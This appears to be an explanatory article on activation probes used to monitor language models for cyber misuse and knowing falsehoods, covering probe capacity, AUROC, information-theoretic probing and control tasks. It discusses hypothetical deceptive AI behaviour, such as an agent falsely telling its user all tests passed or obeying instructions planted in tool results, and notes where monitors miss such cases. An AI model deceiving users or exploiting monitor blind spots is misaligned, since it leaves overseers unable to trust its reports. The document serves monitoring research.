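# Reading the Model or Doing the Task: How Expressive an Activation Monitor Can Be

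## What an activation monitor is, and where its answer can come from

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes text and reports whether some property is present, such as the user wanting help with a cyberattack or the model's reply being a lie. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's entire input and output. Text monitors can be accurate, but running one at every step of a long task is slow and expensive. An activation monitor reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that attaching one to a large model called Beam, with a separate graphics processor for the monitor, slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users connected.

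A correct alarm from such a monitor doesn't show where the answer came from. The language model may have already computed it, so that the classifier only had to detect it, or the classifier may have computed it from less processed information in the model's state. The more a classifier can learn, the harder it is to tell which happened.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every token, called an activation. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the non-profit FAR.AI, studies models in which $d$ ranges from 2,048 to 8,192.

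Layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the activation at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the bare token, the attention terms bring in information from other tokens, and the MLP terms (small neural networks that work on one token at a time) transform what is there. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the last word of a reply can carry a good deal about the whole conversation.

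A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from these vectors. The researcher collects transcripts and labels each one, 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The model then processes each transcript with its weights frozen, and the researcher records the activations at chosen layers and tokens. The simplest probe, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

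$$s(h) = w^\top h + b.$$

A logistic function turns the score $s$ into a probability, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts for their probes, and in half of them the model's reply contains a falsehood.

If the probe then does well on transcripts it was not trained on, the property is decodable from the activations. This doesn't show whether the model uses the property, but Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter can work without an answer to that question.

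### Scoring a probe

Most papers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive transcript scores above a randomly chosen negative one. With $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the two scores, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. But an operator running a probe must pick a score at which the alarm goes off and accept the resulting false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at such a threshold. The threshold is set so that at most, say, 5% of harmless transcripts trigger the alarm, and recall is the share of harmful ones that do. At a threshold calibrated to 5%, the misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues detected 93.1% of harmful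 passages, and a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but low recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If six of 100 harmless transcripts score above every harmful one and the other 94 score below every harmful one, AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful transcript also flags those six, so recall at a 5% false-positive rate is zero. Gao got a similar result when monitoring a tool-using agent for signs that it would obey instructions planted in its tool results. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

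The threshold can also be wrong on its own. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-ran a well-known deception probe whose developers had reported a recall of at least 96% at 1% false positives. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and after correcting it, they measured a recall of 73.2%. False alarms also accumulate when a monitor takes several readings per task. If an agent's task gives the monitor ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each at 5%, then by Gao's arithmetic 40% of harmless tasks will trigger it at least once.

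### Capacity and input span

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a probe stronger than a linear function of one activation. One is to increase its capacity, which is the range of functions it can learn. The other is to widen its input span, which is the set of layers and tokens it can read. They trained four probes that differ in both capacity and input span. The parameter counts below are for a model with $d = 4{,}096$.

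| Probe | What it reads | What it can compute | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinearEnsemble | The last token, at six layers taken separately | A weighted sum per layer, averaged over layers | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | The same | A neural network with 256 hidden units per layer, averaged over layers | 6,294,534 |
| EFC | All tokens of the last user and assistant turns, six layers together | A linear readout of averages and of how features vary together across tokens | 3,178,881 |
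| Axial | The same as EFC | A small transformer that attends across tokens and across layers | 7,347,969 |

The second row has more capacity than the top row but the same span. A probe can also gain span with almost no added capacity. For example, Alfano and colleagues describe probes that average a linear score over a sliding window of recent tokens, which is still a linear function but has more inputs. The bottom row differs from the top in both capacity and span. If the axial probe outperforms the linear probe, that comparison alone doesn't show whether it did so because it computed more or because the model had stored the answer at a token the linear probe didn't read.

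### Speaker, reader or probe

Suppose an agent runs a test suite, the log shows three failures, and the agent tells its user that every test passed. A probe correctly raises an alarm. The computation that led to the alarm could have happened in any of three places.

The model may represent that it, as the speaker, is deceiving. In that case, some state in its activations accompanies asserting something it represents as false, and the probe detects that state. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the deception as a reader. Language models comprehend text well, and a summary that contradicts a log is conspicuous. The model could recognise the deception in much the same way if someone pasted in a transcript written by a person or a different model. The third possibility is that the activations contain only what the log reported and what the reply claimed, and that the probe learned in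 training to compare them.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss what must be true inside a model for any deception detector to generalise. Their question is slightly different, but their examples fit this division well. Their easiest case is a feature that must be active whenever the model deceives, which is a speaker's state. They also imagine a feature that separates true statements from false ones regardless of who produced them. This feature belongs to the reader, and they think it would still be a useful input to a lie detector. Their most extreme case is a model that is only a giant lookup table of stored replies. Its internals hold no pattern that marks the deceptive entries, so only a monitor that contains the right answers can catch them. Smith and colleagues are discussing text-based monitors there, but a probe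 with enough capacity and training data could contain them too.

When a learned component attached to a model performs well, the performance may come from the component's own parameters. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), a paper on video models, calls this general difficulty the attribution problem.

Two experiments suggest that the reader's share can be large in practice. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in that test were spontaneous; the rest came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. The detector distinguished the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it could barely do so for the spontaneous ones. Any reader could notice an instruction to deceive in the text. However, some of the replies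 counted as spontaneous lies may hardly have been deceptive. One of them disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, so a detector could reasonably score the two alike.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a cleaner control. It took probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones and tested them on inserted replies that asserted nothing relevant and so contained no lie. The probes still separated the two kinds of instruction.

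The line between speaker and reader can also depend on how a researcher takes the probe score. Hollinsworth and colleagues often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's answer once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and use the difference between the two probe scores. Because the model has then processed an explicit question about its honesty, it may make a comparison that it never made while writing the reply.

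### Properties of the transcript and properties of the model

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. Some properties are transcript-level, meaning that the visible text settles them, and misuse is the standard example. To label their training data, Alfano and colleagues had a language model cut each conversation into passages and take each passage through a fixed graph of questions about their cyber policy. A passage got a label only when every branch still open led to the same verdict. This procedure never refers to Beam's state. Other models had written some of the conversations, and the researchers passed the recorded text through Beam to collect activations. A monitor of this kind should exploit the model's comprehension as a reader. If the probe works out part of the answer itself, the operator loses nothing as long as the alarms stay correct on new conversations.

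Other properties, such as deception, are model-level and depend on the state of the model that produced the words. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, adopt the definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They observe that a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat it without any belief about whether it is true.

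One of the trained models assumes that its user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms. But when asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information about that. An ordinary model could truthfully give the same reply, so the reply alone reveals little about whether a model has made such an assumption.

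A reader can't tell those two replies apart from the text, but a probe on the activations might. Gao notes that any one model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so they contain no information that the full input lacks, and a probe can beat a text classifier without revealing hidden intent. But two models with different weights produce different activations from the same words, and the difference may include the belief in question. Because the two conversations are identical as text, a probe can only use this difference by reading the model's state as speaker.

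Cooney and colleagues draw a related distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. On the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it is useful even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. On the strong hope, it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Only the strong hope requires knowing where an alarm comes from, because an alarm that reflects the skill of a reader or a probe is not evidence about the speaker's beliefs.

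### Knowing falsehoods

Deceptive intent is hard to establish even in principle, and Smith and colleagues discuss a more modest target, statements a model makes while believing they are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues build on this. Let $r$ be the final reply in a transcript and $C$ everything before it. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model $M$ if $r$ asserts at least one statement $s$ that $M$ believes is false given $C$, written $\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$. A true statement counts if the model believes it is false, but not merely because it is misleading. $C$ includes the model's written reasoning, which the reply can contradict.

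The weight then rests on "believes". They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.
- The model asserts it once some pressure is removed. They find exam questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, for example, and then add a hint that pushes it towards another letter.
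- The model does well on training data that it could not have fitted without taking the statement in. This covers common knowledge, and also goals that a researcher has deliberately trained into a model.

A falsehood is contextual when the model's belief rests on evidence in the context. Otherwise it is introspective, and a labeller has to know something about the model. Falsehoods about well-known facts fall in between. Hollinsworth and colleagues call them pseudo-contextual, because a labeller can assume without checking that a competent model believes, for example, that Paris is in France.

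The training data were contextual and pseudo-contextual falsehoods, a sensible choice because the same labels then work for every model. But a contextual falsehood is a property of the transcript, even though its definition mentions belief. The label is assigned because the evidence was in the text, on the assumption that the model took it in. A probe can match such labels perfectly by using the model's comprehension as a reader, and training doesn't reward it for finding the speaker's state instead. Only introspective falsehoods can test whether it finds that state anyway.

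Researchers disagree about whose belief counts when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) judge lies against what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant. By this standard, a model told to play a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat, even though the character is sincere. They chose this standard for safety reasons, since users see the same false claim either way. Cooney and colleagues instead judge a statement against what the model believes in the context where it makes the statement. They allow that a role-playing model may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it is not lying. The same probe, if it followed the character's beliefs, would fail the first test and could pass the second.

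### Two bits

A toy example shows what the probe itself can contribute. A model stores two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let $a$ be 1 if a document says that a file exists, and let $b$ be 1 if the model's reply says so. The monitor must report whether $a$ and $b$ differ, which means that the reply contradicts the document.

A linear probe computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. To rank well, it must score the mismatched cases (1,0) and (0,1) above the matched cases (0,0) and (1,1). But (1,0) outscores (0,0) only if $w_1$ is positive, and (0,1) outscores (1,1) only if $w_1$ is negative, so the probe loses on one of these pairs whatever it gains on the other. The same is true of $w_2$ and the remaining two pairs, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights. Standard training ends with both weights at zero, and the probe outputs a probability of one half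 for every input.

(A hand-set rule can do a little better than that sounds. Raising the alarm when $b - a > \tfrac{1}{2}$ catches every reply that invents a file, with no false alarms, and misses every reply that denies a real one. It is a small case of AUROC hiding what happens at a particular threshold.)

A neural network with two hidden units solves the task perfectly:

$$\max(0,\, a-b) + \max(0,\, b-a) = |a-b|.$$

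If the model stores $a$ at one token and $b$ at another, a probe that reads only one of the tokens is at chance however large it is. A linear probe stays at 0.5 even when it reads both tokens, so a wider input span does not substitute for a more expressive probe here.

The model's activations contained everything needed for the answer, but the model never compared the document with its reply. It could not act on the mismatch, because it holds nothing that registers one. Barez and colleagues would say that the mismatch is computable from the representation without being encoded in it. That seems a better description than saying that the model did most of the computation and the network only decoded the answer, but we can give it only because the example stipulates what the model stores. Imagine a second model that stores $a$, $b$ and a third number that is 1 when they differ. The network is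 perfect on both models, so we cannot distinguish them by its score, whereas the linear probe is at chance on the first model and perfect on the second.

This argument for trusting linear probes can fail if the model stores a different third number. Suppose it stores the product $ab$, which is 1 when the document and the reply both say that the file exists.

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a + b - 2ab$ | Differ? |
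| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

A linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 now gets every case right. The activations hold no more information than before, since $a$ and $b$ already determine $ab$, and none of the three stored numbers shows by itself whether the document and the reply differ. The model did the multiplication, the one step that a linear probe cannot do, and the probe computed the weighted sum.

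## The argument that reading a representation and learning the task are the same

The two-bit example depends on the assumption that the model's work can be separated from the probe's. In 2020 a group of computational linguists argued that probing allows no such separation. If they were right, the designer of a monitor could ignore the probe's capacity and use the most accurate probe available.

The dispute began with probes trained to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers took the probes' high accuracy as a sign that BERT encodes grammar. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford University asked whether high accuracy might show only that the probe had learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) replied in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the choice between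 reading the representation and learning the task is a false dichotomy.

### From mutual information to bigger probes

Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the model's activation at one of its words, and $T$ the label to predict, for instance whether "love" is a noun or a verb there. The argument starts from a definition. To ask how much $R$ encodes about $T$, on this view, is to ask for their mutual information:

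$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The entropy of the label, $H(T)$, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after looking, for an observer who knows exactly how probable each label is given each activation.

Nobody knows those probabilities, but a probe $q$ estimates them. Its average loss on new examples, the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, equals $H(T \mid R)$ plus a penalty for every way in which the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. The penalty (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) is never negative, so every probe yields a lower bound:

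$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(T)$ at 3.61 bits for English parts of speech. Their best probe on BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the label, up to sampling error.

Every probe underestimates the same quantity, and the one with the lowest loss underestimates it least, so a researcher who insists on a linear probe gets a worse estimate. In the two-bit example, the activations carry 1 bit about whether the document and the reply differ. The linear probe gives an estimate of 0 bits and the small network gives an estimate of 1. On this account, the linear probe is a bad instrument, and "the probe learned the task" has no separate meaning.

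### No more than the sentence

The same definition has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues derived themselves. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no function $c$ applied to a variable can increase its information about anything else:

$$I(T;R) \geq I(T;c(R)).$$

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't carry more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they also carry no less. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions then gives $I(T;S) = I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$.

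In 2020 the proviso rested on the informal argument that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for the decoder-only transformers behind current chatbots. A model's last-token activation is a smooth (specifically, analytic) function of its weights, and two different prompts can share an activation only on a set of weights with zero volume. Random initialisation almost surely misses that set, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested.

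So the assumption holds, even for untrained models. A transformer with random weights carries exactly as much mutual information about grammar, malware, or lying as the same transformer after training. If probing measures mutual information, training the model makes no difference to the result. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence and wrote that a perfect probe teaches us about language, not about the representation.

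Each step after the definition is sound, so the definition is the part to doubt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a maths problem with a unique answer determines that answer, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$ for question $X$ and answer $Y$. Under this definition, a model that can solve the problem has no more information about the answer than one that can't.

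Before leaving mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues did try to measure something narrower with it. They defined a control function $c$, which strips something out of the representation, and called the resulting loss of information the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Their main control function removed context by replacing each word's activation with a fastText vector, which is the same for a given word in every sentence. They estimated the gain for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 neural networks per estimate and keeping the best on validation data. BERT beat the control on parts of speech in only five languages. It did so in all eleven on dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), and they reported that BERT held at most 12% more information than the control.

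The 12% figure comes from an early model, and it also depends on the denominator. It is the English gain of 0.55 bits divided by the label's total entropy of 4.48 bits. The control left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained when only the word was known.

In the part-of-speech results, the measured gain was negative for six languages, even though the data-processing inequality implies that the gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. That explanation is reasonable, but it means their numbers reflected how easily a probe could learn from each representation, which their definition leaves out. They acknowledged this and urged others to define "ease of extraction" properly.

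### Two causes of a low loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, accepted the framework and argued that Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy survives inside it. They rearranged the equation for the probe's loss:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is constant, so a low loss has two possible causes. The representation may contain a lot of information about the label, or the probe may closely fit the true probabilities, which they equate with learning the task.

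This matters when someone compares representations. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and probes on layer 10 and layer 20 both reach a loss of 0.3 bits. Layer 10 might hold 0.7 bits of information about the label, all of which its probe extracts. Layer 20 might hold the full bit, but have a worse probe that misses 0.3 bits. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases. But when all the probes read the same representation, only the KL term varies, so the advice to prefer the probe with the lowest loss still holds.

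Their remedy was to judge probes against a control and not by raw loss. They showed that the gain and Hewitt and Liang's own control, which retrains the probe on random labels, have errors of nearly the same form. In practice the two criteria agreed only weakly: over more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between them was between 0.09 and 0.16. (Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement, because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations just as low.)

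The decomposition does not give a monitor's designer an adequate defence of the dichotomy. A KL term of zero means that the probe has extracted all the information in the representation about the task, but not whether it detected a stored answer or worked it out. When the probe is the small network, $I(T;R)$ is 1 bit and the KL term is 0 both for the two-bit model, which stores only $a$ and $b$, and for the model that also stores their mismatch. The linear probe's KL term is 1 bit on the first model and 0 on the second, so the models differ in what a limited probe can extract.

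### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes the observer's computational limits in its definition of information. Its example is a set of encrypted messages that an army has intercepted from its opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. An analyst who can't break the code can't use the messages, but could learn a great deal from a decrypted copy. Yet decryption is only a function applied to the messages, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase their mutual information with the plans.

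Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of functions that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty is then the loss of the best predictor in that family, and usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that it achieves:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right], \qquad I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R).$$

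$H_\mathcal{V}(T)$ is the same quantity for a predictor that sees no input. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For any smaller family, the data-processing inequality can fail, so computation can create usable information. For example, if an observer reads English but can't break codes, decrypting a message raises the usable information from about zero to whatever the plain text reveals.

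The two-bit example shows how much depends on $\mathcal{V}$. The label $T$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, which happens half the time, so $H_\mathcal{V}(T) = 1$ bit. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the linear probes, with score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ passed through a logistic function. Writing $\ell(u) = \log_2(1 + e^u)$, the average loss over the four equally likely cases is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\ell(s_{00}) + \ell(s_{11}) + \ell(-s_{01}) + \ell(-s_{10})\right].$$

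Because $\ell$ is convex, this is at least $\ell$ evaluated at the average of the four arguments. That average is always zero, since $s_{00} + s_{11}$ and $s_{01} + s_{10}$ both equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. So the loss is at least $\ell(0) = 1$ bit. A linear probe with zero weights achieves this loss, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

Now let $\mathcal{V}$ be networks with two hidden units, which can compute $|a-b|$. A network with the score $k(2|a-b| - 1)$ has a loss of $\log_2(1 + e^{-k})$ in every case. As $k$ grows, the loss approaches zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

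| What the model stores | Mutual information with the label | Usable by linear probes | Usable by a two-unit network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $a$, $b$ and $ab$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $a$, $b$ and the mismatch itself | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Mutual information is the same in the second and third rows, which differ by a multiplication, while the information usable by linear probes rises from zero to its maximum. But the last two rows have identical values, so usable information doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer itself or only a quantity from which the answer is easy to compute.

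In more recent work on information theory, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction by treating information as inherently dependent on the observer. It describes the claim that deterministic processes can't create information as a paradox that comes from assuming unlimited computation.

Pimentel also revised the earlier approach in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) write that the earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pretrained model. They replace the ideal observer with a learner that has seen $N$ labelled examples, and measure how much a representation lowers its loss. Processing the input can now help, because a good representation lets the learner improve with fewer examples. A representation can also hurt when data is very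 scarce: probes on BERT and similar models predicted English dependency labels worse than a baseline that used only the frequency of each label, because they overfit the high-dimensional input. As $N$ grows, the measure converges to mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and otherwise to usable information.

### Conditional probing

Usable information also gives a better way to subtract a baseline than training one probe on the representation and another on the baseline $B$, such as the word without its context, and comparing their scores. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this comparison misleads. A representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words would score below the baseline, since most words aren't ambiguous, even though it holds exactly the information the baseline lacks.

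Their alternative gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives $B$ together with the representation, the other receives $B$ together with a vector of zeros, and the difference in their losses estimates

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B, R).$$

Simple subtraction had suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. Conditional probing with linear probes corrected this finding by showing that the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context stays accessible much deeper into the network.

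Hewitt and colleagues also responded directly to the 2020 argument, from which Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing is not meaningful. A code that assigns every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, but nobody would call the two equally useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing was never meant to measure mutual information.

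For a monitor, $B$ could be the features of a text classifier, and the conditional quantity would measure what activations add to those features. But the result still depends on $\mathcal{V}$. Suppose the text features supply $a$ and the activation supplies only $b$. Neither alone gives any information about the mismatch, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls synergy. The activation adds 0 bits with linear probes but 1 bit with a two-unit network, which compares $a$ and $b$ itself.

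### What activations offer a monitor

All of this applies to deception and misuse as well as grammar. Gao observes that a given model's activations $R$ are a fixed function of its input, or $R = f_\theta(S)$ for weights $\theta$ and transcript $S$. The observation applies even to model-level properties such as beliefs. If a belief $T$ is some function $g$ of the activations, then $T = g(f_\theta(S))$, so the transcript determines it for a given model. The same is true of a belief that shows only in how the model would answer other questions, because the weights determine those answers too. Anyone with the weights can run the transcript through the model and examine the result.

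The transcript alone is not enough when the model could be one of several. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(T;R) \leq I(T;S,\theta),$$

so the ceiling is the transcript plus the weights. If the model trained to assume a female user and an ordinary model are equally likely to have produced the same reply, the text carries 0 bits about which one did, and the activations can carry the full bit. An operator who monitors one known model has no such doubt to resolve, and what activations offer there is computation that the model has already done.

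That computation can matter a great deal. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from the activations at one layer. It tries candidate tokens in turn, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose activation matches. On 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, this took 28 seconds on average. The activations already contained the prompt, but recovering it required running the model many times. A text monitor that had to work out what a model believes from the transcript alone would face a similar task without the weights.

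One way to measure how much the computation helps is to count the labelled examples it saves. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models, varying each probe's inputs. Probes given no hidden layer reached an average AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, while those given the hidden layer nearest the output reached 0.92 after training on 100.

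Not all of the thirtyfold reduction in data comes from the model's computation. The probes' text was supplied as a compressed count of tokens, which discards word order. It also included no system prompt, which in this dataset either asked for the truth or told the model to lie. The model received that prompt, so its activations could carry information missing from the probes' text. A fair comparison would give a capable reader the entire transcript.

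*Why2Speak* (2026) raises a similar problem of interpretation. It compares probes for a model's decision to intervene or abstain with a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt. The probes were only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, and substantially better afterwards. By then the activations also reflected the words of the reasoning, which were not part of the classifier's input.

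*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a stronger baseline for a different task, predicting what will happen later in a story. It fits the same kind of probe to the model's activations and to a separate commercial model's embeddings of the text so far. Even with this baseline, the paper states, better predictions from activations show an advantage over those particular embeddings and probes, not that the text lacks the information. Embeddings are themselves the output of a large computation, so the experiment compares how two models process the same words.

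*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) uses a tighter design that also keeps the model fixed. It repackages a finished conversation as a single user message, with tags to mark who said what, and runs the same model on it. It then trains a separate monitor on the new activations to predict the same labels. The difference in performance between this monitor and the one trained on the original activations estimates the extra usable information in the original run, when the model was a participant in the conversation rather than its reader.

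### Choosing a probe family

Once the definition includes the family $\mathcal{V}$, we can't say how much the activations encode without specifying $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property, and say the reasons for that choice must come from outside the theory; for a monitor, those reasons come from what the monitor is for.

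For misuse and other transcript-level properties, it doesn't matter who did the work, so the 2020 advice to use the best probe still applies, and the operator can choose the largest family that the budget allows. The amount of data also limits the choice. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample, and this bound grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks with the number of examples. Usable information is also defined as an average over one distribution of transcripts, so an estimate may not hold for others. With full access and the most data, the probes of Goyal and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

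A rich family of probes is unsuitable for testing model-level properties, because the probe can make the comparison itself. Reporting usable information for a series of growing families is more informative. In the second row of the table above, usable information jumps from 0 to 1 bit between linear probes and two-unit networks, which shows what operation the probe had to supply. If the score is already high for the smallest family, the probe can have contributed less, although the row with $ab$ shows that it may still have performed the final step.

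*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the model component that would use the information, so that its score measures what that component could extract. For the two-bit model, that component might be the MLP in the next layer. An MLP can compute $|a-b|$, so the small network would be the right probe and its score of 1 bit would be correct. The score would mean that the model is one layer away from being able to register the contradiction, which is useful to know but is not evidence that the model has registered it.

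## Measuring how much the probe contributes

The two-bit example specifies what the model stores, but nobody knows this in advance for a real model. Researchers therefore estimate the probe's contribution indirectly. They train the same probe again without something it might have relied on, such as the true labels or the model's training, and measure how much worse it performs.

### Random labels for words

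Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each distinct word a fixed random tag. If "dog" is assigned the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test data counts as an adverb.

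ELMo can't have computed these tags, because they have nothing to do with language. A probe can still predict them, but only by identifying the word and outputting the tag it had in training. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well a probe can memorise one tag per word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
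| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task but made it much worse at memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help. With 40% dropout, the large network's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1.

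ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Since many words nearly always have the same part of speech, a probe can often predict the part of speech from identity alone. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may therefore be weak evidence of how well it represents grammar.

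### Control tasks on larger models

Recent work replaces the words with other units that recur in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as recovered. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the stricter control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen, so they detect something besides position.

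These controls work because the same words and positions recur in the test data, so a probe could learn their random labels. If a researcher instead shuffles labels across individual examples, memorizing them doesn't help on the test data, and every probe fails regardless of capacity. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, control probes trained on shuffled label sequences stay within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline.

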